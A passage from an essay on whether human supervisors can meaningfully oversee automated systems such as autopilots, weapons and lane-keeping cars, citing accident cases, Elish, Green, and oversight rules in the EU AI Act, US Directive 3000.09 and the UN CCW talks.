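Suppose the display is so good that noticing and understanding take no time, and that the system stops instantly. If the commander needs half a second to decide and press the button, the time to spare is 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1 seconds, so the system fires before the commander can stop it. A better display would not help, because the only two delays it affects are already zero. Real people are much slower. In the driving experiments, the average response time was 1.6 seconds even with the fastest design.

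The commander does have real control earlier, when deciding whether to switch the system on in a street full of people. That decision might take several minutes, and a display showing the danger area around the vehicle would help. Designers could also build in more tracking by making the system hold its fire when it detects a bystander. But the rocket might then kill the crew. Someone has to decide beforehand whose safety comes first, because half a second is not long enough to make that moral decision.

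Most autopilot problems leave more time than this. Vakil's side-view display predicted the mode change on an overly steep climb, which gave pilots about an extra minute. A display that only makes the current state easier to read might save a second or two. Prediction is usually more useful to a supervisor who is short of time.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a supervisor who has responsibility for an automated system without control over it can take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

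One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, to which a misleading display contributed. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. The operators made serious mistakes, including cutting back the emergency cooling water, but they had a false picture of the plant at the time.

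A better display can increase the blame placed on the supervisor. If the HOLD label had been on a head-up display in front of the Asiana captain, a lawyer could have argued that he had no excuse for missing it, even though the label would have been little use to a pilot who did not know what it meant.

Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, asking whether a different person with the same training would have done the same thing. Johnson and Pritchett's experiment is close to a direct version of this test. Ten of their 12 pilots either let the aircraft descend to 500 feet before taking over or flew it into the ground. A pilot who did the same on a real flight would have performed about as well as most of them, so it would be unfair to call that pilot unusually careless, even with a flight path vector in view.

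Records can also help the supervisor. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a book chapter on meaningful human control, suggests accountability becomes clearer if people can prove they did what they reasonably should have done at the critical stage. A recording of the display would help, because investigators could check whether it showed the information, for how long, and whether the information was correct. They would still need something like the substitution test to decide what a person could reasonably have done with that information.

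### When the supervisor excuses the design

Ben Green objects to the rules that require a supervisor. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight they require. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing out that an official has the last word, and the official takes the blame if something goes wrong.

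Green wrote about government decisions in areas such as criminal justice, but the argument also closely fits the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. The NTSB found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure, which set off several other alerts at the same time. The design looked safer than it was because Boeing's assumption did not account for the distraction of those alerts.

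A head-up display could be misused in the same way. A manufacturer might argue that an autopilot needs fewer safeguards because its mode is now in the pilot's forward view. A regulator would have no good basis for accepting that argument without a direct test of mode labels on a head-up display.

Still, supervisors sometimes catch failures that automation cannot handle. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. The system could not assess whether a five-missile attack was plausible, but Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

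His situation also met most of the six requirements. The exception was the display, which was wrong. But he understood the system well enough to doubt it, had minutes instead of seconds, and had the authority to report what he believed. He could also compare the warning with evidence from a different source.

One dramatic success proves little, and some other officers would surely have passed the warning on. But accident reports are biased the other way, because they describe the failures that supervisors missed, while a pilot who catches a wrong mode in time may never mention it. In De Boer and Hurts's survey, few automation surprises led to an undesired aircraft state. Some of the rest were probably harmless, but pilots must have corrected many others.

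Green's proposal allows for such cases. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as intended, before they rely on human oversight. The same demand seems right for cockpit displays. Researchers would plant failures in experiments and count how many the supervisors catch in the time available. A designer can fairly count the pilot as a safeguard if there is evidence that pilots can catch the failures, but otherwise the automation should be safe enough to fly even if the pilot notices nothing.

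### What the law expects of a supervisor

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of the danger of trusting it too much. They must also be able to override its output or stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

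These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some systems for running electricity grids and road traffic. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, calls the new schedule the most important change in practice.

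The amending law also weakened a general duty to train people. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Compliance is therefore easier to show, but it is weaker evidence that staff have learned anything.

Aircraft come under the Act only indirectly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Aviation authorities remain in charge of certification. The amending law's introduction does not count AI meant only for user assistance or convenience as a safety component. A cockpit display that used AI to filter information could hide an important mode change, but it might fall outside even the indirect rule if its maker presented it as a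 convenience.

The AI Act does not cover purely military systems. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, including attacks by armed drone wingmen. It does require interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires training in what the system can and cannot do.

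Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years, and have mostly moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control". The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group (the CCW GGE on LAWS), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Human Rights Watch argued in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the choice of term mattered less than what it covered. It was more worried that the draft had dropped a requirement for a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it.

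That requirement, or something close to it, had returned by August. In its comments on the new draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) linked the requirement to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. A commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot limit them as the law requires.

The convention's 128 member states agreed on a set of basic elements on 4 September, according to Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented them the following week, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement for control and human judgement, and risk-reduction measures that depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced last-minute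 changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

Governments still disagree about what the agreed words require. Russia's delegate said each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye interprets the references to control and judgement as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control over a weapon.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Because the convention works by consensus, their opposition blocked the mandate. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should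 be binding.

These texts differ in how much a supervisor is expected to understand. The table includes UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping rule, because it governs a handover to an ordinary driver.

| Text | Understanding the system | Intervening | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The design must make it possible | The supervisor must be able to override or stop the system | Law, but not yet applicable |
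| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Required through the interface and training | Operators need clear procedures for deactivating functions | Defense Department policy |
| UN elements on autonomous weapons | People must be able to understand the use and likely effects | Control and judgement required, but states disagree about the form | Not binding |
| UN Regulation 157 | No test of the driver's understanding | The driver must be available and able to override the system | Binding where countries apply it |

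Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring only that someone can intervene. The car checks for signs that the driver is present and alert, such as blinking or movement, and lets the driver take over by steering or braking. A driver can pass every check without knowing why the car has issued a takeover request. Even Article 14 requires only that supervisors *can* understand the system, so a provider could comply even if a particular supervisor did not understand it.

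On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The call has no legal force. If the compact requires only that a person can switch a system off, a government could comply by providing an off switch and someone to operate it.
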